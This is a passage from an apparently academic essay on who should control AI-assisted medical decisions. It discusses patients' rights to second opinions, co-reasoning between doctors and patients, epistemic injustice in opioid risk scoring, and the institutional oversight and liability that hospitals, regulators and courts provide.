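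Ploug and Holm use "second opinion" to mean an assessment that the first doctor and her team haven't influenced. Because the patient asks for it herself, it can catch a mistake on which the doctor and the program agree, which Kempt and Nagel's automatic second opinion can't.

A 2023 argument for a second opinion has five premises. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. AI will inevitably harm some of them through inaccurate or biased decisions. A second opinion protects them against some of this harm. Rights such as consent and refusal protect them less well. There is no compelling reason against a second opinion.

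Ploug and Holm's argument is most persuasive when it compares a second opinion with consent and refusal. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but loses its benefits. As the benefits grow, she will be tempted to agree without thinking, as people already do with routine consent. A second opinion lets her keep the benefits. Ploug and Holm add that it also helps to correct the inaccuracy, which refusal leaves in place. That is true for her own diagnosis, but the software will make the same mistake with the next patient unless somebody reports it.

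The argument is weaker on who has to provide the second opinion. Ploug and Holm admit that a right to protect oneself doesn't directly oblige a health service to supply the means. They reply that informed consent doesn't follow directly from a right to autonomy either, but is still an accepted way of securing it. The analogy helps, but a second opinion can cost far more than a conversation about consent, and they don't say which second opinions a public service or insurer should pay for.

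Ploug and Holm have a good reason for tying the right to a second opinion to AI. A doctor can reconsider a diagnosis when a patient questions it, but a "locked" model, which has stopped learning, always gives the same output for the same data. A chatbot may vary its answers, but a diagnosis that changes without any new facts gives patients little reason for confidence. The second opinion must therefore come from a physician or a substantially independent AI system. Ploug and Holm would let patients choose between the two for now, and think that AI alone may eventually be enough.

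A second opinion from an AI system is more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. If two systems each judge correctly whether a patient has a disease in 90 of 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, the second will contradict nine of the first one's ten mistakes and nine of its 90 correct answers. When their results conflict, either is equally likely to be right. That is worth knowing before an operation, but somebody still has to decide which result to act on. If both developers trained their systems on the same records, the systems may share most of their mistakes, and the second opinion will confirm them. Ploug and Holm leave the question of what makes one system independent of another to future research.

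They also defend an opposite right, that patients should be able to choose software alone if it would probably do better than software with human participation, much as some people let a pump set their insulin. Anyone who wants the patient to be the final arbiter will find this hard to reject, because a patient who has the final say can choose to leave the doctor out.

### Choices that change little

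A patient can formally have several of these powers and still not affect what happens to her. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations produced after a system has decided can give people a false sense of control and even shift blame onto them. For example, a program that selects patients for extra care might tell a man that he would have qualified if he had seen a doctor twice more last year. He knows the reason but can't do anything about it. If his health gets worse, others may hold him partly responsible because he seemed to understand the system. Lima and colleagues fear that developers could use patients as scapegoats in this way, and note that explanations can deceive even people trained in AI.

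They show that this could happen but not how often it does, and their argument doesn't count against every explanation. The woman with the dark toenail found a false entry in her record. If the clinic deletes it and runs the software again, the result may change. Chiodo and colleagues' test for a human in the loop also applies to patients, because her answer gives her control only if a different answer could change the result.

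A choice that passes that test may still involve less deciding than it appears to. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces an irreversible, life-changing decision while aware of the life she is giving up. She drifts if inertia or procedure carries her into the same future. Ji argues that even with plenty of options, people can drift while appearing to opt, because AI has already influenced which futures look realistic or responsible.

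Ji's argument opens with a security guard in Guangdong whom a chatbot convinced that he had a publishing contract for his poems, but it also applies to hospitals. An 84-year-old man with failing kidneys chooses from three dialysis schedules listed by the hospital's software, which left out care without dialysis because it was set to maximise survival. His consent to the schedule looks valid, and he has no reason to seek a second opinion that might reveal the missing option. Patients can also lack a real choice about whether to use AI. If a clinic offers an AI reading of a scan today or a radiologist's in five months, hardly anyone with a worrying lump will wait.

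Still, patients have always chosen from lists that someone else has shaped. Doctors also leave out options, from habit or to save time. It would be unreasonable to require a list that nobody has shaped, but the argument does support a duty to tell patients what is missing and why. Ji asks for more, including "existential honesty" about the limits of prediction. For the man with failing kidneys, that would mean admitting that he can't learn from a survival estimate what it will be like to spend three days a week on a machine. These demands matter much more for dialysis or stopping cancer treatment than for a course of antibiotics.

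### Patients who can't decide, and emergencies

All four powers require a patient who can use them. Sepsis often makes people confused, and some arrive unconscious. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes hard paternalism, which overrules a competent and informed patient, from soft paternalism, which protects someone who can't adequately assess her own interests. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, but whoever practises it still needs to know what the patient would have wanted. A fixed ranking is most dangerous for these patients, because they can't object to it.

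A patient's earlier decision can still count after she loses the ability to decide. Suppose an old man, while still able to decide, tells his nurse that he wants only comfort. If he is delirious by the time the software recommends antibiotics, his decision should stand, but he can now enforce it only through the nurse's note.

Some people write such instructions down in advance. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* considers using AI to help people with mental illness draft them. It argues that the patient must be able to understand how the AI works, and warns that the software might favour one side if the parties to the document disagree. Instructions about AI itself are harder to write than instructions about ventilators, because nobody knows what software a hospital will use in ten years.

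When a patient has left no instructions, relatives and doctors may disagree about whether to continue treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI could identify where they differ and which facts they have wrong, and could make the doctors' prognosis more reliable. This would help a family that expects a recovery because it misunderstood a test result. But it wouldn't show whether the patient would have wanted two more weeks on a ventilator. A daughter who has talked to her mother about it is a better source on that than the doctor or the software.

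In an emergency, even a patient who can decide may not have time to contest an AI's recommendation. Ploug and Holm note that patients can currently get second opinions only for non-urgent treatment, because another doctor has to study the case. But doctors are more prone to automation bias under time pressure, so a right to a second opinion would be most useful in emergencies, when patients are least able to use it. A hospital could have an independent system check every emergency scan automatically. That might catch mistakes, but the hospital would then be deciding when a second opinion is needed, and the patient might never hear of it. A clear-headed patient with sepsis can refuse antibiotics in a few seconds, but she has to decide within an hour or so, and contesting the recommendation properly could take days.

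## The patient as a partner in reasoning

A patient who consents to a treatment, refuses it or contests a diagnosis is responding to an AI output that someone else has already interpreted. Salloch and Eriksen want her to take part earlier, while the doctor is still working out what the output means and whether to believe it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* mainly argues for this co-reasoning.

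### Fellow workers

The argument draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Immanuel Kant. People who reason together don't start out in agreement, and nothing guarantees that they will reach it. None of them can decree what counts as a good reason, so each has to make claims that the others can challenge. Kant called people in this position "fellow workers". O'Neill says that being one takes effort, because it means trying to think from other people's standpoints, listening to them and seeing the point of what they contribute.

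Salloch and Eriksen conclude that a doctor who relies on an AI recommendation should let the patient challenge it. Even a patient who knows no medicine can help test the recommendation, because her questions make the doctor spell out his or her reasons, and she can report facts about her illness that nobody else knows.

For example, a man of 58 takes one tablet a day for high blood pressure. At a check-up, the clinic's software recommends adding a second drug. "According to the program, your pressure is still too high," his doctor says. He asks which readings it used, because his monitor at home has been showing about 125 over 80. She hasn't looked, so she opens the record and finds three readings, all far higher, from a single evening in the emergency department. "That was when I broke my wrist," he says. Pain raises blood pressure, so those readings are a poor guide to his usual level.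 The doctor leaves the prescription unchanged and asks him to bring in a week of readings from home.

The man needed no medical expertise for this. He asked a question the doctor could have asked herself, and he supplied a fact that the software had not connected with the readings. The recommendation may still be right, since home monitors can be inaccurate, but nobody in the room had good grounds for it yet.

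Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to help improve the software. They quote a clinician who tested a decision aid and doubted that patients could grasp the concept of "uncertainty". They point out that this is a factual claim, which the clinician could have checked by talking to patients.

### Integrating principles

O'Neill's work also offers a way for fellow workers to handle conflicting principles. Ethics guidelines for AI list principles such as accuracy, explainability and respect for autonomy, and usually tell readers to balance them when they conflict. O'Neill objects that there is no scale on which to weigh one against another. She thinks good judgement means interpreting each principle in the light of the others until a course of action satisfies them all. For example, a surgeon can't make up for careless operating by being scrupulous about consent. When a surgeon operates urgently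 on an unconscious patient, Salloch and Eriksen would say that the principle of consent has reached its limits, because the concerns it protects aren't present in the usual way. They wouldn't say that the patient's welfare outweighs consent.

They apply this to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A patient may be satisfied to learn that the program looks for patterns, that experts labelled the data it learned from, and that its designers set it to miss few cancers, even though this means more false alarms. A highly accurate program could be explained in this way even if nobody can trace its calculations. Salloch and Eriksen add that doctors can't work out what a principle requires without listening to patients, so patients should take part in this judgement too.

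O'Neill compares integration to solving equations, where finding the answer may require several constraints. Many pairs of numbers satisfy *x* + *y* = 10, but adding *x* − *y* = 2 leaves only *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Integration fails if someone also insists that *x* = 5, because no pair satisfies all three constraints and somebody has to give one up. Medicine has similar conflicts, such as the one between avoiding missed cancers and avoiding false alarms in screening, which no reinterpretation of "accuracy" will remove. Salloch and Eriksen accept that some conflicts remain, for instance when doctors and managers want an efficient system that patients can't understand. Attempting integration is still a good way to find out whether a conflict is real before anybody gives something up.

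### How this differs from shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, doctors and patients decide together using the best available evidence. Salloch and Eriksen argue that the usual descriptions give the patient too small a role. In these descriptions, the doctor has the knowledge and "empowers" the patient, who then states her preferences. If the doctor had asked the man with the broken wrist only how he felt about taking another tablet, she would have respected his preferences but missed the problem with the readings. Salloch and Eriksen want patients to empower doctors too, by contributing claims about what is true.

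Salloch and Eriksen's proposal differs less from existing accounts of shared decision-making than they suggest. *Premature consent and patient duties* describes Sandman and Munthe's account, in which doctor and patient present and compare reasons, and both must be willing to revise their initial values. The patient in this account already does much more than report preferences. Salloch and Eriksen's main addition is to apply this kind of discussion to software output, and to insist that the patient may know something relevant to whether the output is right.

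Official advice rarely goes that far. The American Medical Association encourages educating both patients and doctors about the promise and limits of AI, but Salloch and Eriksen suspect that it only wants patients to understand their own preferences and opportunities better. Salloch's institute recommends that patients be able to ask their doctors how AI works and why they are using it in a given treatment, according to idw, a German science news service. This would let a patient start the conversation, but the doctor could still answer her questions without learning anything from her.

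### Does having to give reasons help?

Salloch and Eriksen expect co-reasoning to reduce automation bias. A doctor who knows her patient will ask "why?" needs a better answer than "the computer recommended it". She has to consult her own judgement to find one, and may then notice that the recommendation doesn't fit.

They support this with general research on accountability, which found that people reason in a more balanced way when they know they will have to justify themselves but don't know what kind of reasons others will want. Evidence about automated advice is less encouraging. Salloch and Eriksen also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which holding users more accountable, or telling doctors about automation bias, did little to reduce it. In a 2008 experiment, people who had seen an automated system fail deferred to it somewhat less, but mostly when it gave the kind of advice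 that had been wrong.

Salloch and Eriksen think patients could succeed where those measures failed, because a conversation puts different and more dynamic pressure on the doctor. A patient can respond to a weak answer with another question, which a training course can't do. They would combine this with screens that show the relevant data beside each recommendation, so that the doctor has something to check. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that tests it with AI advice, and the closest evidence they cite suggests the opposite.

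Other research doesn't fill the gap. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses four tools under development and notes that nobody has yet studied in detail how professionals and patients interact with them in clinics. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that research has focused largely on simple decisions and on systems with little capacity for interaction.

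A proper test would have to count the harm that patients' questions can do as well as the good. The doctor who reviewed 100 sepsis recommendations in the earlier example corrected 4 errors and ended up with 88 right. If patients' questions led her to correct 6 errors instead of 4, she would end up with 90 right. But if she also dropped 3 more correct recommendations because she couldn't explain them to patients, she would end up with 87 right, one fewer than without the questions.

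She also needs reasons to give. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper from September 2026, a useful explanation should help clinicians tell the alternatives apart, show which evidence supports or weakens each one, and point out missing information. For the man with the broken wrist, a dated list of the readings would have been enough. Without it, the doctor might have told him, truthfully, that the program had learned from thousands of similar patients, and he might well have accepted that and taken the second drug.

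### Too demanding, too vague, too much responsibility

Salloch and Eriksen answer three objections, the most obvious being that co-reasoning is too demanding for doctors and patients, especially patients with limited capacity to decide. They reply that parts of medicine already work this way, so they are describing the principles behind existing practice rather than imposing an ideal. They add that co-reasoning is one of several principles, and that people should interpret it together with others such as efficiency.

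The second reply makes the proposal more realistic but also easier to evade, because a busy hospital can always cite efficiency as a reason to skip the conversation. *Shared decision-making with older people on TReatment Escalation planning for Acute deterioration* suggests that this is likely. In 2024, a researcher who is also a doctor spent four months in the emergency department and acute medical unit of a city teaching hospital, watching clinicians plan with older patients what to do if they suddenly got worse. All the patients were mentally capable of taking part, but the study still found obstacles, under headings such as "A cog in the hospital machine" and "A reluctant conversation". Having to explain software as well would make these conversations longer.

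Staff may also share control mainly over low-risk decisions. *Patient Participation in Decision‐Making During Nursing Care* (2025) reports that hospital nurses and patients collaborated most often in low-risk situations, such as choosing the type of needle for a drip. If doctors do the same, they will reason with patients about when to have a blood test but leave them out when the software recommends major surgery.

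Salloch and Eriksen respond to the objection that co-reasoning is too vague by saying they left it vague on purpose, because what it requires depends on the treatment, the stage of the consultation and the patient. Children and people with dementia, for example, need different arrangements from other patients. A checklist may be enough in one clinic, while another may need different software or courses for patients. That vagueness is reasonable in a philosophical article, but a hospital can't train its staff to "co-reason" without saying what they should do. For blood pressure software, staff could be told to show the patient which readings the program used, and ask whether any look wrong, before changing a prescription. This takes less than a minute, and it would have caught the mistake even if the man had been too shy to ask.

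The third objection is that the proposal burdens patients with too much responsibility. Salloch and Eriksen answer it with a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. Treating someone as answerable means addressing her as a person who can respond to reasons and reflect on her claims and commitments. Holding her accountable means treating her as someone who may deserve sanctions if a decision falls short of accepted standards. Under the usual argument for a human final say, the doctor is both answerable and accountable, since she must justify the treatment and take the blame if it was a bad one. Salloch and Eriksen want the patient to be answerable only. The doctor can ask the man why he trusts his home monitor, and he should think about it. But if the monitor turns out to be faulty and he has a stroke, in their view his part in the decision does not make him partly to blame.

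Patients seem to see it the same way. Most of those interviewed in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gundlack, 2025) held physicians responsible for decisions based on AI. In practice, though, others may not respect Salloch and Eriksen's distinction. If a note in the record reads "discussed AI recommendation, patient agreed with reasoning", a hospital's lawyer may later cite it against the patient, even though the distinction explains why that would be unfair.

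### The car mechanic

One short reply to the proposal comes from Holm and Ploug (2024), the two scholars who called for a right to contest AI diagnoses. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, they compare the patient to the owner of a car. A Danish mechanic trains for four and a half years and knows far more about gearboxes than her customers do. She does them no injustice by giving a very simple explanation of why the car won't reverse, but she would wrong them by refusing to explain when asked or by dismissing their description of how the car behaves. An owner can also rely on her skill, leaving the car in the morning and collecting it in the evening.

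Holm and Ploug conclude that unequal knowledge is not unjust in itself. Doctors should be open to co-reasoning and help any patient who wants to take part, but patients have no duty to do so. Asking for an explanation and contesting a decision are also optional.

The comparison is limited because nearly all car owners want the same thing from a gearbox, while two patients with the same disease may want quite different treatment. Still, Holm and Ploug are right about the duty. A woman in pain who says "you decide, doctor" has not failed at anything. Salloch and Eriksen can accept this and keep most of their proposal. A doctor who can't predict which patients will ask for reasons should prepare reasons for all of them. She has less need to do this if she has learned that her patients rarely ask.

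Holm and Ploug also deny that AI makes much difference to the argument. If talking to patients improves doctors' reasoning, it does so whether or not software is involved. They have support from the experiment in which bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they believed it came from a human expert or from AI. So co-reasoning may be a good rule for medicine in general, and hospitals have more reason to adopt it as software gives doctors more advice.

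Salloch and Eriksen write that a simple explanation can be enough to establish trust, and that trust is "the success condition of explanations in this context". Holm and Ploug's most damaging criticism is that a doctor who followed this would mention the features of a system that inspire trust and suppress those that undermine it, which would be deceptive. A better test is whether the explanation helps the patient notice when a recommendation doesn't fit. The man with the broken wrist got a good explanation by that test, although he probably trusted the software less afterwards.

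They add that the doctor is often the one who most needs someone to reason with. She may rely on a pathology or scan report that a colleague prepared with AI, and have no easy way to discuss it with that colleague. If her patient asks why a lump is described as suspicious, the doctor can only read out the report.

### Where co-reasoning runs out

*Limitations of patient-physician co-reasoning in AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Kostick Quenet and Ayaz, 2024) discusses limits under two headings, reasoning capacity and not knowing what we don't know. A patient with sepsis, for example, may be too confused to question anything. No conversation, however capable the people in it, could have revealed why the pneumonia program failed outside the hospital that developed it. Co-reasoning is suited to faults that show up in a single case, such as a misleading reading or a chart entry that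 belongs to another patient.

Rosalind McDougall, who warned of computer paternalism, asks in her reply whether being a fellow worker is right for all patients. In *Co-Reasoning in Context*, Lang and Smith (2024) discuss critical care and distinguish ideal from non-ideal settings for co-reasoning. Intensive care often seems the least suitable setting, since many patients are sedated and doctors must make some decisions within minutes. Relatives can provide some of the missing information. A daughter may know that her father had been short of breath for a month before he collapsed, which could change the diagnosis, but she can't report what he feels now. Some decisions also allow more time. Doctors may have to start a ventilator at once and then have several days to decide with the family whether to continue.

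### Patients and doctors with chatbots

*What are patients doing in the loop?* (Herrmann, 2024) considers patients as fellow workers in the everyday use of medical AI. e-Patient Dave (2024), a patient advocate, describes people who used AI to prepare for an appointment and be more effective partners to their doctors. One of them, Hugo, said "At last: autonomy!" of his new freedom to explore a topic for as long as he liked. These are an enthusiast's stories and don't show how often such preparation helps. It could help, for example, if a patient who has asked a chatbot what can raise a blood pressure reading arrives with the right question. But if the clinic relies on the same model, patient and doctor may bring the same mistake to the appointment and take their agreement as confirmation.

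In a reply listed on PhilArchive, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues find the case for patients as co-reasoners compelling and discuss how language models could fit into that process. Some evidence suggests that these models would be good at explaining. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* cites research in which their answers to patients' questions on an online forum were better and more empathetic than physicians' answers. A model could also keep answering questions long after the doctor has had to leave.

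The risk is that a language model would also do the doctor's part of the reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen's mechanism works only if the doctor has to look for reasons and struggles to give any when there are none. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, including the second blood pressure drug. If the doctor reads that out, she answers the patient without opening the record. A model that suggests questions to the patient is therefore more useful here than one that suggests answers to the doctor.

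### When nobody believes the patient

Co-reasoning also requires the doctor to take the patient's word seriously. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or convey it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's example is postnatal depression before medicine recognised it.

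*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, by Giorgia Pozzi and Filippo Santoni de Sio, applies this to NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Doctors and pharmacists see the score in the patient's record. The full list of inputs is not public, but according to research the paper cites, the inputs include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault, and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which people in rural areas have to make. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently going from doctor to doctor for drugs had cancer.

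A hospital discharged one woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, because of her high score, without giving her a chance to explain herself. Her record turned out to include medicine for her pet, which had raised the score. In Holm and Ploug's terms, her case involved injustice and not just inequality. She didn't claim to know more about opioids than her doctors did, but she knew who had taken the medicine, and they could have checked.

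Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which such a system can keep patients' reasons out of a decision. Staff may treat a patient as a source of data and ignore what she tells them. After repeated dismissals, she may lose confidence in her ability to contribute. Or she may still be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects nobody to understand or value what she says. For the first, the paper includes reports of doctors ending conversations or refusing prescriptions after seeing a high score. The other two are plausible inferences, since nobody seems to have measured them in NarxCare patients.

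This matters for control because a system can't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition if nobody hears the patients' reasons. Salloch and Eriksen hope that treating patients as fellow workers will protect them from epistemic injustice. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that participation alone doesn't guarantee justice or control, even if everyone has a formal chance to speak. The patients with the most to say may stay silent when a doctor asks if they have any questions.

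Believing patients more readily can also do harm, because some people who ask for opioids misuse them. Epistemic justice requires only that a doctor give each patient the credibility they deserve, which often means checking what the patient says. But a doctor who checks and believes the patient may still feel unable to act. In many states, doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and even their licence, so following the score is the safe choice. The score may therefore determine what she prescribes, even though she officially has the final say.

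### Taking part and deciding

Suppose the man with the broken wrist comes back with a week of home readings, and they are high after all. His doctor now agrees with the software, but the man doesn't want the second drug because a similar one made him dizzy and he is afraid of falling. She explains the risk of a stroke and offers a lower dose, and he understands her but still refuses.

Co-reasoning has succeeded here in that the two no longer disagree about the facts and each knows what the other is worried about, but it doesn't determine what happens next. Salloch and Eriksen discuss who should take part in the reasoning but give no rule for when it ends in disagreement. For conflicts that persist, they look to representative bodies in hospitals, where patient groups, staff and administrators deliberate about how to use such systems. Those bodies can make the policy fairer, but they don't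 decide whether this man takes the tablet.

The answer has to come from the patient's right to refuse, so the man decides, and he doesn't take the drug. *Premature consent and patient duties* reports an objection by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress to the idea of sharing such decisions. They argue that approval and authorisation belong to the patient, not the physician.

The ideal of doctor and patient as fellow workers creates some tension with the patient's veto. Fellow workers owe each other reasons, and a patient who is expected to give them may feel that she has to win the argument before she can say no. A frightened patient who can't explain her refusal is a poor co-reasoner by Salloch and Eriksen's standards, but her refusal is still valid.

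## Institutions as the party in control

The man with the high home readings can refuse the second blood pressure drug, but neither he nor his doctor has any say over the pressure at which the software recommends it. The developer or the clinic set that figure, and the clinic bought the software and let it use readings from the emergency department. The institutional argument is that control belongs with the organisations that choose, configure, monitor and withdraw a system. When a doctor spots a misleading reading, only that patient benefits unless the clinic stops the software from using such readings for everyone.

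Organisations can also find faults that individuals can't. Suppose sepsis software misses 10% of cases in most patients but 30% in patients on kidney dialysis. A doctor who treats five dialysis patients with sepsis in a year can expect the software to miss one or two. Even at a 10% miss rate, it would have a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five, so she has little reason to suspect a pattern. A group of hospitals that treats 500 such patients would count about 150 misses where it expected 50.

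An institution with these powers is "in command" in the European Commission's sense, but it needn't be the final arbiter of a patient's treatment. A hospital can choose the software and set its threshold, yet still let the doctor's decision stand when she disagrees with the software. The institutional argument concerns where lawmakers should put the main safeguard.

### Who can change what

Price's three levels of governance divide up the work of checking a system. The power to change it is divided differently.

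| Institution | What it can change | What is out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the goal the software pursues, default thresholds, updates | Staffing and working habits on the ward |
| Hospital | Whether to buy, which wards use it, who reviews outputs and for how long, when to stop | The model itself, and any setting the developer has locked |
| Insurer | Which uses it pays for, what evidence it wants first, its own claims software | What happens at the bedside |
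| Regulator | Which products developers may sell, for what purpose and on what evidence | Whether a product suits a particular ward |
| Public body, such as a health authority or elected council | Whether a public service should use a system for this purpose at all | Daily use |

An insurer can refuse to pay for scans read by software that nobody has tested on patients like its members. But insurers also use software themselves, and the reports about Cigna suggest that they may need supervision when they do.

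The hospital has the most ways to control the software, but some of them work only if the developer cooperates. For example, a hospital may want fewer false alarms when only the developer can move the threshold. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes contracts that require the developer to announce important changes and hand over version histories, audit logs and results for different groups of patients. The hospital could also pause the software, go back to an earlier version where possible, or end the contract. The law doesn't generally give hospitals these rights. If a hospital can't get the essential terms, Liu and Liu think it should restrict the use or decline it. Because small hospitals have little bargaining power, Liu and Liu suggest shared contract templates and pooled expertise.

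Hospitals can't assume that the regulator has done the checking. Liu and Liu cite an examination of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, for which developers had reported 505 clinical performance studies. Only 41 of those were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the results, and 12 were randomised. Developers may have run other studies, but hospitals can't rely on unreported results.

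### Proving that oversight works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others stress that officials may depart from the software's output, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms as the policies expect. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without addressing their problems. Having a human reviewer makes the algorithm look safe, and the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer when it does harm.

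Green discusses the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested for theft in January 2020 after facial recognition software mistook him for a man on a shop's security video. Officers were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The detective work was poor, but blaming it leaves open whether the department should have been using the software and why it expected detectives to catch the software's mistakes.

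Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. Then the public would review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Human reviewers could stay if the agency can show that they help.

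A public hospital would therefore have to test its review procedure before adopting the sepsis software. It could give its doctors 100 old cases with the software's recommendations, to review at the pace of a real night shift. If the doctors introduced more errors than they corrected, as in the earlier example, the procedure would have failed. The hospital could then test a procedure in which doctors reviewed only the uncertain recommendations. It couldn't adopt the software merely because its policy required a doctor to approve every recommendation.

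This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run such a test, unlike the person it harms. But doctors who know they are being watched may take more care than they will after years of using the software, and tests on old cases miss anything that wasn't recorded. The hospital would therefore have to keep measuring after it adopts the software.

A more serious difficulty is that Green's rule requires more evidence for the new system than for the practice it would replace. Nobody has to prove that tired doctors recognise sepsis well enough by themselves. If they don't, patients may die while the hospital collects evidence about the new system. A limited trial on a few wards could produce that evidence and help some patients in the meantime, so the objection is stronger against a slow procedure than against requiring proof.

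Public approval is also easier to organise for one police department's facial recognition than for a hospital's dozens of systems. An elected body could approve types of use, such as ranking referrals by urgency, and leave individual products to the hospital. Green wrote about government algorithms, so lawmakers would have to extend his proposal to private hospitals and insurers.

### A community with the power to suspend

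Abulibdeh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about health care in their *Lancet* Viewpoint of June 2026. They give three connected reasons why an individual overseer fails. The first two, mentioned earlier, are the constraints on clinicians and the blind spots of a single neutral reviewer. The third is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale.

More time and training would ease the constraints on clinicians but would do little about the blind spots or the inequities. Institutions can also miss harms to overlapping groups. For example, among four equally large groups of patients with sepsis, software might miss 15% of cases in Black women and white men, and 5% in white women and Black men. A hospital that compared women with men, or Black patients with white patients, would find that the software missed 10% of cases in each group. Neither comparison would show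 that Black women were three times as likely as white women to have their sepsis missed. A committee has the data to discover this, but will do so only if someone thinks to examine race and sex together.

The Viewpoint draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people who help keep an unjust system running share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them did anything blameworthy. On this view, asking which clinician failed to catch an error is too narrow, because it leaves out the roles of the developer, the managers who bought the system and those who decided how many patients each clinician would see.

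Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. In clinical discussions, AI would be one source of input among several, an idea close to Salloch and Eriksen's co-reasoning. Communities would govern these systems, with the authority to suspend harmful ones. Liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The second remedy differs from an advisory panel because it includes the power to suspend. A hospital can ignore a panel's advice, and it may want to if the software saves money. A community body would have no savings to protect. But it isn't obvious who the community is. The hospital's patients, the people who live nearby and the groups the software serves worst could all claim to be the community, and they may disagree.

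Suspension can also do harm. If the sepsis software finds most patients' infections earlier than the staff would, switching it off because it does badly for dialysis patients makes the others worse off without finding any more cases among dialysis patients. It would be better to keep the software and have staff watch dialysis patients as if it didn't exist. A community body therefore needs powers between doing nothing and switching everything off. Liu and Liu suggest something similar for uses that are high-impact or that patients can't avoid. Representatives of those affected could require the hospital to reconsider a system, or pause it, but a majority of them couldn't waive safety duties or protections against discrimination.

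The Viewpoint adds that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that oversight requiring someone to be always available is unrealistic and may even add to the risk. This strengthens the case against relying on individual clinicians. But institutions there may not be able to take over, since a hospital with too few doctors will probably also have too few data specialists.

### Moving liability to organisations

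The case for organisational liability is partly about fairness, since the doctor didn't design or buy the software, and partly about incentives. Suppose a hospital could spend £50,000 a year on connecting nurses' notes to the sepsis software, preventing one injury a year that costs £200,000 in compensation. The hospital saves £50,000 by doing nothing if the doctor's insurer pays the compensation, but saves £150,000 by connecting the notes if it has to pay the compensation itself.

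The effect of this reform would depend on the country. In the NHS, the hospital already pays when a doctor it employs is negligent, so reform there would change what courts count as fault more than who pays. If a negligence claim starts with what the doctor should have noticed, the court may never consider the threshold or the rota.

Others have proposed regulating organisations directly, including Zhang, Mattie and colleagues in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (2022). *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) offers a plan for English law that is more cautious than the Lancet Viewpoint's. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, wants those who design, approve and endorse a system to share the burden of justifying its use, while the clinician remains legally accountable for bedside decisions.

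In Berz's scheme, a doctor has a duty to use or follow a system only if it meets further conditions besides being more accurate than doctors on average. The regulator must have approved it, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies work and are worth their cost, must have endorsed it. Before anyone adopts the system, its users must be able to learn what it is for, where its data came from and how well it performs. When it makes a recommendation, the doctor must be able to understand why in clinical terms.

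Once all this is in place, the doctor needs a better reason than unease to depart from the system. Good reasons would be that the patient differs materially from those the system was designed for, or that he refused its use after hearing what it does.

This would relieve doctors of having to judge a complex model's statistics by themselves, which they can't do, but it would not always protect them from blame. NICE's endorsement supports a doctor who follows the software within its limits but leaves one who doesn't more open to blame. Berz shifts the work of justification to institutions more than the liability, so Abulibdeh and colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

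Berz thinks courts could draw an inference against a hospital that keeps no record of what the software recommended and what the staff thought of it. A court reasoned in the same way in *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, where an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. It viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. The inference depends heavily on whether there was a duty to keep the record. In another case, a court declined to draw one from a missing call log because nobody had been obliged to preserve it. The EU AI Act will help patients in the EU here, because it will require hospitals, as deployers, to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months.

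Liability can also discourage justified overrides. If a hospital must pay for every harm that follows an override, its lawyers may tell doctors never to override the AI. A court should therefore consider both how the decision turned out and whether the hospital gave its staff the means to judge the AI's output well.

### When everybody is responsible

Critics of institutional control worry that it will replace one person who can be blamed with a group in which nobody can be. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and brain surgery, describes governance in many health systems as fragmented, with clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers each holding part of the responsibility when something goes wrong. English courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself if the defendant controlled whatever caused it, but Berz says this rarely works for AI, because well-tested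 software still makes mistakes and several parties control it.

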